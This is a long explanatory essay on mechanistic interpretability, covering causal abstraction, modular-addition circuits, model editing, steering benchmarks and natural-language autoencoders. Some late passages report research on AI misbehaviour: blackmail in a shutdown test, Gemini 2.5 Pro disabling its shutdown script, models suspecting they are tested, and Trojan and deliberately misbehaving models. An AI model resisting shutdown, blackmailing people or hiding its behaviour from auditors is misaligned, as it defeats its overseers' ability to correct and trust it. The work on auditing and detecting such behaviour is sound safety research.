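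A singular sentence then has the activity (−1, 0) and a plural one has (1, 0). Patching u from the plural sentence into the singular one gives (1, 0), which doesn't affect the output because the model ignores u. Patching v changes nothing, because v is 0 in both. But patching the diagonal direction halfway between them, (u + v)/√2, raises its value from −1/√2 to 1/√2, which adds 1 to both u and v and gives (0, 1). The model now writes "are" because v is positive, but the patch made v positive by setting up a connection that the model never uses.

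Wu and colleagues replied that a direction is not wrong merely because later layers ignore part of it, since a real representation may include such a part too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that the problem can arise without an ignored or dormant direction. In a small language model that handles English grammar well, they looked for a feature that no speaker would expect, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found a direction that let the subject's gender control the verb.

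Their other example is one that researchers might well have believed. People carry a one when they add 27 and 64, and the hypothesis that language models do the same comes from an established benchmark. Sutter and colleagues found a direction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that seemed to carry the one, because patching it changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But removing the two-dimensional space containing that direction only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that a backup mechanism could have hidden the damage, so the ablation is strong evidence rather than proof.

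They also found that, for ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the direction in the activity that separated singular from plural subjects was also the one that changed the verb. In the two misleading cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Passing an interchange test is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for an algorithm to describe what a network does. Sun and Toneva (2026) make the same point in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

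### How specific a cause should be

Even when we have found a real cause, we have to choose how precisely to describe it. In "Mental Causation" (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon trained to peck only at red things, who pecks at a scarlet triangle. Saying she pecked because it was scarlet is too specific, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one, and saying she pecked because it was coloured is too general, since she would have ignored a blue one. Yablo requires a cause to be proportional to its effect, so here the cause is the triangle's redness, which is enough to produce the peck and includes no unnecessary detail.

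We face the same choice with the hand-built network for comparing pairs. After the swap, its answer changed from no to yes. The proportional cause is that the first pair now registered as a mismatch. Saying that h1 and h2 became 3 and 0 is too specific, because 2.9 and 0 would have produced the same answer. Saying that activity in the first layer changed is too general, because many changes there would not have affected the answer. A causal abstraction can help us find proportional causes because it groups together all the activity that makes the same difference to the result.

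Networks can be alike at one level of description and different at another. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count its entries. They built 100 networks from each program and scored how hard it was to tell networks apart by their internal activity, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Networks built from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while sorting and counting networks scored 0.01. The programs are therefore six procedures at a fine level of description and two families, sorting and counting, at a coarser one.

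The explanation "It sorts the list" is proportional if we ask why a network behaves like a sorter rather than a counter, but too general if we ask why it puts the largest number first. The right level of detail also depends on how precisely we describe the effect. A plural subject explains why a language model wrote "are" rather than "is", but if we ask why it gave "are" a probability of 0.83 rather than 0.80, the particular noun may matter too.

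## Mechanistic explanation: the parts and how they work together

Explaining how a language model gets from a plural subject to the right verb requires describing a mechanism. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce certain changes from start to finish. In one of their examples, a nerve cell signalling to its neighbour, the entities include small sacs of a chemical in the first cell and receptors on the second. The activities include releasing the chemical and the chemical binding to a receptor, and they have to happen in the right place and order.

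Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) adds a test for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behaviour, and triggering the behaviour should change what the part does. A neuron that responds to postcodes may pass this test, but a computer's power supply fails it because it works the same way whichever application the loan model receives.

The exclusive-or network shows why an explanation may need to describe how causes are organised as well as list them. Its output is h1 − 2·h2, and the causes of that output are the two inputs and the two middle neurons. If we change the −2 to −1, the causes are the same and each middle neuron still does the same calculation. But the output is now 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which is the ordinary "or". To explain why the two networks compute different rules, we have to say how the neurons' contributions combine.

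### Studying networks like organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They say most work on explainable AI uses a divide-and-conquer strategy, with one method for each kind of user and situation. LIME, for example, can show which inputs mattered for one output, but it does not show how the network works as a whole, which people need to know to foresee failures in new situations.

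One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label would show what misled CLIP, but not why it relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

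Their main example is a study by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families by what they respond to, such as lines or colour contrasts. They then traced the connections from neurons that respond to curves back towards the input. Simple edge filters feed into neurons for lines and rough curves, which feed into the curve detectors. The team ruled out the rival explanation that these detectors respond only to particular curved objects by showing that they also respond to artificial curves of any colour or filling.

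Finally, the team set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the original, and found that it responded to images in much the same way. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, which the account would probably have failed if it were false. The result is strong evidence about curve detection, which involves about 50,000 of the network's parameters. However, it is weaker support for their larger hope of explaining whole networks, because detecting curves is only an early step in classifying an image.

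### Four conditions

Not every account of a network's insides is mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that a mechanistic explanation has to meet four conditions:

- It is model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself. A chatbot may combine a network with a search tool and a procedure for choosing words, and an account of how these work together is about the system instead.
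- It is ontic, which means that the things it mentions are real, as far as anyone can tell. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk, the story has steps but there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it goes from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions real atoms but no steps. Similarly, "metals expand when heated" states a law, whereas a mechanistic account would describe how the atoms vibrate more strongly and move further apart.
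- It is falsifiable, which means that an experiment could show it to be wrong.

These conditions exclude several accounts that are useful for other purposes. McCoy and colleagues' account explains language models' mistakes by what training rewarded, and doesn't describe any steps inside the model. The clerk's rule about income doesn't describe any either.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network. An explanatorily faithful one also has intermediate steps that match the network's activations, layer by layer. Their example of the second kind is an account of how a small network adds numbers.

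### A network that adds by turning

Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. This uses the numbers 0 to 112 and starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training and learned to add the rest correctly.

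According to their account, the network turns numbers into angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w is the angle between one number and the next. It then adds the angles of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest:

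score(c) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle in the last expression is then zero or a whole number of turns.

An ordinary clock makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 has the coordinates (0.5, −0.866) and 3 has (0, 1). The identities give

cos = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

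sin = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the coordinates of 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The score for 1 is 0.866² + 0.5² = 1. The score for 2 is 0.866 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.866 = 0.866, and the score for 7, on the opposite side of the clock, is −1.

With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer on a single circle scores almost as well as the right one. The network therefore uses five circles, on which a step from one number to the next covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 parts of a full turn. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, which scores 1 on every circle. The wrong answer 45 is eight steps away. It scores 0.998 on the first circle, because eight steps of 14 parts almost complete a turn, but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles counted equally, 45 would score about 1.4 in total and 37 would score 5.

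Nanda and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence for this account. The weights that represent the input numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, five of which the rest of the network uses. Of the 512 neurons in the main layer, 433 closely follow a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula's values left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output clearly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions of activity that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

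The account also helped to explain grokking, the pattern in which the network memorised its training examples early, stayed bad at new sums for thousands of rounds, and then suddenly became good at them. Because Nanda and colleagues knew what mechanism to look for, they could measure how far it had developed at each stage. It grew gradually between about round 1,400 and round 9,400, while performance on new sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers, so someone who knew only the network's scores would have thought that it learned to add all at once.

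### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argue that networks can learn different algorithms for the same sums, so a network that always gives the right sum may not add in the obvious way. They trained networks to add modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, and "Pizza" for another method that some of their networks seemed to use.

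On a clock face, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and so do 6 and 7. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre of the clock as the midpoint between 6 and 7, as do the midpoints of all other pairs with that sum. Pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line. A network can therefore add two numbers by averaging their points and working out which line the result is closest to. The area closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

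This method has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. On a single circle, the scores are:

Clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock always gives the right answer a score of 1. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7, where the numbers are close together on the circle, but only 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7. Networks make up for these low scores by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs far apart on one circle are closer on another.

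Zhong and colleagues used the formulas to tell the methods apart. They measured how much the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers. They also slightly changed the internal representation of each number separately and measured how similar the effects were. The effects should be the same for the Pizza, which averages the two representations, but not in general for the Clock. The table compares their two main networks.

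| Measure | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the right answer's score from distance (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the effects of changing either number | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy when only three circles are left | 100% | 91% |

The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which a transformer can do with its attention layer. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The researchers had fixed the attention in the Pizza network so that it could not multiply. When they varied the strength of attention between fixed and ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the rest used lines or more complicated shapes.

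Later work has cast doubt on whether these are two algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. For a group of neurons with the same frequency in each network, they plotted the sums that reach those neurons for every pair of inputs. If a network follows the Clock, the points should lie on the edge of a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as happens when two points on a circle are simply added. Both groups of neurons also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible, does not arise naturally.

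If that is right, Nanda and colleagues correctly described what their network had computed by the end of its main layer, but not the step that produced it. Their ablations could not have shown which method the network used, because they mostly tested which frequencies it needed, and both methods need the same ones. The explanation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi chose as an example of faithfulness at every layer may therefore be wrong about an intermediate step.

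The differences in the table are still real, but whether they make the Clock and the Pizza different algorithms depends partly on how much detail an algorithm includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one more general procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. In the networks, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and only the correct answer scores well on every frequency.

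People who just want the sums have no reason to care how the network computes them, but an engineer who wants to make the network smaller does. When only one circle was left, the Pizza network failed completely on pairs of numbers that were certain distances apart, while distance made no difference to the Clock network. The dispute matters most to scientists who hope that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If they do, an explanation of one network may carry over to others. Otherwise, researchers may have to start again with each new network.

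### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models also learn to add, although they are trained mainly to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the model in which features replaced many of its neurons, traced which features contributed to the answer, and checked important steps by intervening on the original model.

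The model adds the two numbers along two parallel paths. One uses their approximate size to estimate a sum of about 92. The other works on the last digits, and contains a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but if the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

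When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. The model was trained on many explanations like this, but it had to develop its own way of adding during training, so its explanation may not match the method it uses.

Claude's description is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, and a child who wants to learn addition should follow it. It does not explain how Claude produced the number. The difference would matter to an engineer investigating mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the one gets 85, but if the model misestimated the size of the sum, it could give 105 as easily as 85.

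The account of the two paths is also incomplete. The substitute model only approximates the original, and the team reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### One correct division into parts?

Anthropic's researchers described Claude's addition in terms of features, but they could also have used neurons, layers or larger groups of features. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) express the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", which suggests that a network has natural parts to discover. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, quote this phrase as an example of an assumption they reject. They argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network, and that the best division depends on the goal, such as controlling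 the network's outputs or detecting deception.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the first side by adapting a well-known defence of scientific theories. If physics were not at least roughly true, its successful predictions would be a miracle. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activity layer by layer, including the effects of interventions, it is probably close to the network's actual mechanism. They also believe that every network has one ideal explanation of this kind. The argument is weaker on this point, because if several incompatible explanations predict equally well, we cannot tell from their success which is true.

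They do not think everybody should therefore want the same explanation. Someone who needs a guarantee about a network's behaviour will want more precision than someone who wants to make a crude change to it. So a network could have a single mechanism, and different people could still need different explanations of it. This view is compatible with much of what Williams and colleagues say, but not with their denial that there is one true set of parts.

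The dispute affects how researchers interpret a common problem with sparse autoencoders. Before training one, they must choose how many features it can use to describe a network's activity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained several of different sizes on a small language model. The autoencoder with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a code that represents computer data as letters and digits. The one with about 4,000 features had three, which responded to letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encoded ordinary text. In a much larger model, Templeton and colleagues found a San Francisco feature that became two features when they increased the total from one million to four million, and eleven at 34 million.

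Researchers call this feature splitting. People looking for a network's true features see it as a sign that the method is flawed, because the number of features should not depend on a setting the researcher chose. Williams and colleagues reply that it is a problem only if there is one right number of features. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real level of life. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity when they explain the brain, or explain the firing itself by how channels in the cell open and close.

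This reply works well for base64. A company that wants to block all base64 can use the single broad feature. An engineer who suspects that people are hiding forbidden requests in base64 needs the narrower feature for base64 that encodes text. The two descriptions are compatible because the narrower feature covers part of what the broad one covers.

Other cases are harder because competing explanations serve the same purpose. Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", then checked every circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that each gave all the right answers without the rest of the network. On average, they could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two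 algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places. In every case, the researchers wanted to explain the same behaviour and applied the same standard.

The exclusive-or network with two neurons shows how one circuit can have more than one interpretation. Its neuron h1 is 0 if both inputs are 0, and otherwise 1 or 2. We can say that h1 detects whether at least one input is 1, and that the output is 1 if h1 detects this and h2 does not detect that both are 1. Or we can say that h1 detects whether both inputs are 0, with an activation of 0 meaning yes. The output is then 1 if h1 does not detect that both inputs are 0 and h2 does not detect that both are 1. These interpretations use different logic gates, but the difference is little more than a choice of words. A large number of interpretations is therefore less worrying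 if many of them differ only in this way.

Rival circuits are a more serious problem because they imply different answers about which neurons produce the network's behavior. An engineer who wants to repair the network has to know which neurons to change, and she can't learn this just from seeing that a circuit gives all the right answers by itself. It also doesn't help her to say that the right division into parts depends on the purpose, since her purpose is already clear.

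Méloux and colleagues suggest either giving up on a unique explanation and accepting any that lets people predict or control the network, or demanding more of an explanation, for example by combining several kinds of evidence. In the loan model, such evidence came from asking what would happen without h1, which ruled out one of the two perfect circuits. This supports the view that there is a fact about how a network works, even when the usual tests are too weak to find it. It does not show that the tests will always leave just one explanation.

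### When two explanations are the same

To count rival explanations, we need to know when two descriptions are the same explanation. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two accounts of h1 would then be equivalent, since any network that implements one implements the other after a change of labels.

Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use a test based on samples. They make altered copies of two networks by changing parts that do not matter for the task, then compare the internal activity of the originals and copies. If each original resembles its own copies no more closely than it resembles the other original, the score is near 1, and the two networks probably work in the same way. If each is clearly more like its own copies, the score is near 0. Researchers can use the test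 without knowing what the mechanism is, but they must know which parts they can safely change.

Sun and Toneva tried this test on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had traced the circuits for this task and found that models within each family used the same circuit, but the two families used different ones. The test results matched these findings, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Some of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say for certain why.

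Their definition also depends on a choice of how much detail an interpretation includes, and they argue that avoiding this choice leads to absurd results. Williams and colleagues are therefore right that people have to decide what level of detail they need. But once people have chosen a level, whether two networks work in the same way is a fact about the networks that people can get wrong.

The Pythia models in these tests range from about 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest seems to choose the right name in the same way as the smallest. An engineer who wants to know how the largest model does this could save a lot of work by studying the smallest instead, but she would have to compare the models again before doing the same for any other task.

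## Engineering explanation: changing, repairing and checking the network

An engineer can know which circuit a Pythia model uses to choose a name and still have no idea how to make it choose differently. We can test an engineering explanation by comparing how well a change, repair or check goes with it and without it:

gain = result with the explanation − best result without it

Many explanations fail because engineers can already get good results without them, by rewording a prompt, retraining the network on better examples, or replacing it. The bank's engineer had to know what h1 did before she could repair the loan model, but she could have got the same decisions by replacing the model with a rule that approves everyone with a high income. Knowing about the hidden units would have helped her more if she had been tempted by a different shortcut, entering the same postcode value for everybody.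 The model would then approve all hundred applicants if the value were 1 and refuse them all if it were 0.

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, applied this standard to the whole field in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of twelve posts. He observed that almost every plan for making AI safe included interpretability tools, but engineers found little use for them. He argued that if the tools were meant to help with powerful systems in high-stakes settings, they should already have been more helpful with real problems, including fairly simple debugging. He also worked on a benchmark, discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023), that measures whether tools can find Trojans. A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has put in a network and that a particular trigger sets off. Researchers who plant a Trojan themselves know what a good tool should find.

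### Where a fact is and where to change it

It seems obvious that someone who wants to change a fact in a language model should first find out where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption. To locate facts they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues had developed. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

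1. Run the model normally and store its activity. In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored activity at one word in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability comes back:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

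If restoring some layers brought the probability back up to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry information about where the Space Needle is.

To change facts, Hase and colleagues mainly used ROME, an editing method from Meng's team. ROME changes the weights in one layer of ordinary neurons, which it treats as a memory that turns a subject into facts about it. Suppose W is the layer's table of weights and h is the activity that the table multiplies. The edit adds a simple correction to W, so that the result changes from Wh to

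Wh + u(v·h)

Here u pushes the model towards the new answer, and v·h measures how closely h matches the activity for the chosen subject. Ideally, v·h is large when the input is about the Space Needle and close to zero otherwise.

Hase and colleagues mainly measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. An increase from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. They also checked whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and left answers about similar subjects unchanged. For example, after an edit that moves Paris out of France, the model should still place Marseille in France.

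They edited 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already got right. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor normally edit, but the edits worked anyway. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a strong tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the tracing effect was almost unrelated to success. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

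When a method succeeds almost everywhere, a fact's location can explain little of the variation in its success, so these figures alone could exaggerate the point. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other aims such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more room for location to matter, yet the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task closely resembled causal tracing, with the model forced to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even then, an engineer would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early or middle layer.

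Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute, because information builds up gradually as it passes through the model. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also conclude that finding where a model carries information, as causal tracing does, is a different problem from choosing where to edit it. The same is true of the tiny loan model, where unit h1 carries the postcode, but the bank could refuse the two low-income applicants from favoured postcodes by raising the threshold to 2, without changing h1.

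This result also weakens a common test of whether a component is responsible for a behaviour, which is to edit the component and see whether the behaviour changes. If edits elsewhere work just as well, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited component is responsible.

The study covered short English sentences and two models, both small by today's standards, and it located facts only roughly, by layer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that it does help to locate the parts that look up a fact, rather than parts that affect the output. Edits confined to those parts carried over better to other question formats, and further training was less likely to undo them. An engineer may therefore benefit from knowing what a part does, even if knowing which layers matter doesn't help her.

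### Steering and detecting

Engineers can also steer a model, which means altering its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Sparse autoencoders seemed well suited to this because each feature comes with a label and a direction of activity to strengthen or weaken. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the labels of the autoencoders' own features, so in principle every concept had a suitable feature.

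One of the simpler methods is called difference in means:

w = average activity on texts with the concept − average activity on texts without it

Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activity. They detect the concept in a new text by measuring how far the activity points in the direction of w.

In the steering test, the model had to bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). Wu and colleagues combined these with a harmonic mean:

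score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 1.2, and an answer with zero points on even one of the three scores 0, so a model that talks about the bridge but ignores the instruction gets no credit. The detection score is the probability that a text containing the concept ranks above one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
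| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best way to steer the model, although it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The probe was among the best detectors but among the worst ways to steer, so a direction that is good for checking a network may be almost useless for changing it. Word counting also detected concepts well, which suggests that the detection test was fairly easy, because texts with a concept used different words from texts without it.

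Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels were partly to blame for the autoencoders' results. Other researchers had generated the labels automatically, and many described particular words when the feature might have stood for something more abstract. Choosing features with the help of 144 examples per concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later used their own procedure for selecting and labelling features, which greatly improved the results on the same benchmark. Their autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA, so some of the earlier failure came from picking the wrong features. However, their procedure is supervised, and much of the appeal of autoencoders is that they find features without supervision. LoRA also performed much worse than prompting in the original comparison.

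*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes similar disappointments at Google DeepMind. The interpretability team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means making a model forget something. The paper mentions one study in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, but even there they did worse on English-only data.

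The team still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used them to discover, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. When someone already knows what to look for, the team recommends collecting examples of it and using a simpler method. Shone and Dunlap's results with single neurons fit this advice, since classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than the neurons did.

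### Choosing between similar features

A feature's label usually describes the texts that activate it, but an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to know what the feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that became active on the question "What is the color of grass?" Both responded to the word "green" and to texts about green things, and both made words for green more likely. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

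The two features affected different later features. The one that mattered was connected to features for naming colours, and the other to features for writing the codes that represent colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have that effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

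| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts, and words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Texts, and later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, the model did barely better than guessing. Information about later features helped, but the model was still often wrong. These results are preliminary because the test covered only ten groups.

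The same method helped in a safety test where a model discovers that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when they strengthened it. An auditor relying on the labels alone could easily have studied the wrong feature.

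### Descriptions in ordinary language

A more recent tool describes internal activity in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together. The first copy turns a piece of activity, h, into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and the reconstruction. The researchers report success as

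variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

This score is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so a false sentence would do just as well if it let the second copy reconstruct the activity. The descriptions often get the subject right but details wrong. For a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might mention a king of that dynasty who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their general themes and put more trust in claims that recur over several neighbouring words.

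Even so, the descriptions helped them find a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts entirely in English. In the Russian case, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with replies still in the original language. Developers can correct such data, and they could not have found the fault just by reading the strange replies.

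The researchers also tested whether editing the descriptions could change Claude's behaviour. Claude was writing the second line of a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, converted the old and new versions back into activity, and steered Claude with the difference. Its most common endings became "mouse" and "house", but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

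The researchers' most practical test of natural language autoencoders used a model that others had deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents had to find the root cause of the misbehaviour. Agents with the autoencoders did this better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the training data that had caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a similar tool did not help predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The two results are compatible because an auditor can use a vague or partly false description as a hint about where to look, then check it against the training data or with an experiment. Karvonen's predictors had to answer without running the experiment that would have corrected them.

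Descriptions of what a model suspects but does not say are harder to check, because no independent record of its beliefs exists. In audits of Claude, some descriptions suggested that the model believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check this indirectly. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when the conversation really was a test, and less often after the researchers made it more realistic. This supports using the tool as a rough measure across many conversations, but gives less reason to trust any single description.

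### Two teams change their priorities

DeepMind's team had hoped to work out completely how a network computes its outputs. By December 2025 it had given up this goal to work on problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give several reasons. Near-complete accounts of large models still seemed far out of reach, while the models had become capable enough to show some of the behaviour that worried safety researchers. The team had also found it easy to mistake interesting research for progress. For example, it had spent months making autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, without knowing how small the error had to be for the results to be useful.

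Each project should therefore have a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a larger goal. Researchers should try the simplest methods on it first. Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

The team explained one of its own examples without looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems after being warned that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. They used this explanation to repair the prompt, adding that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, though the same repair might not work for other models.

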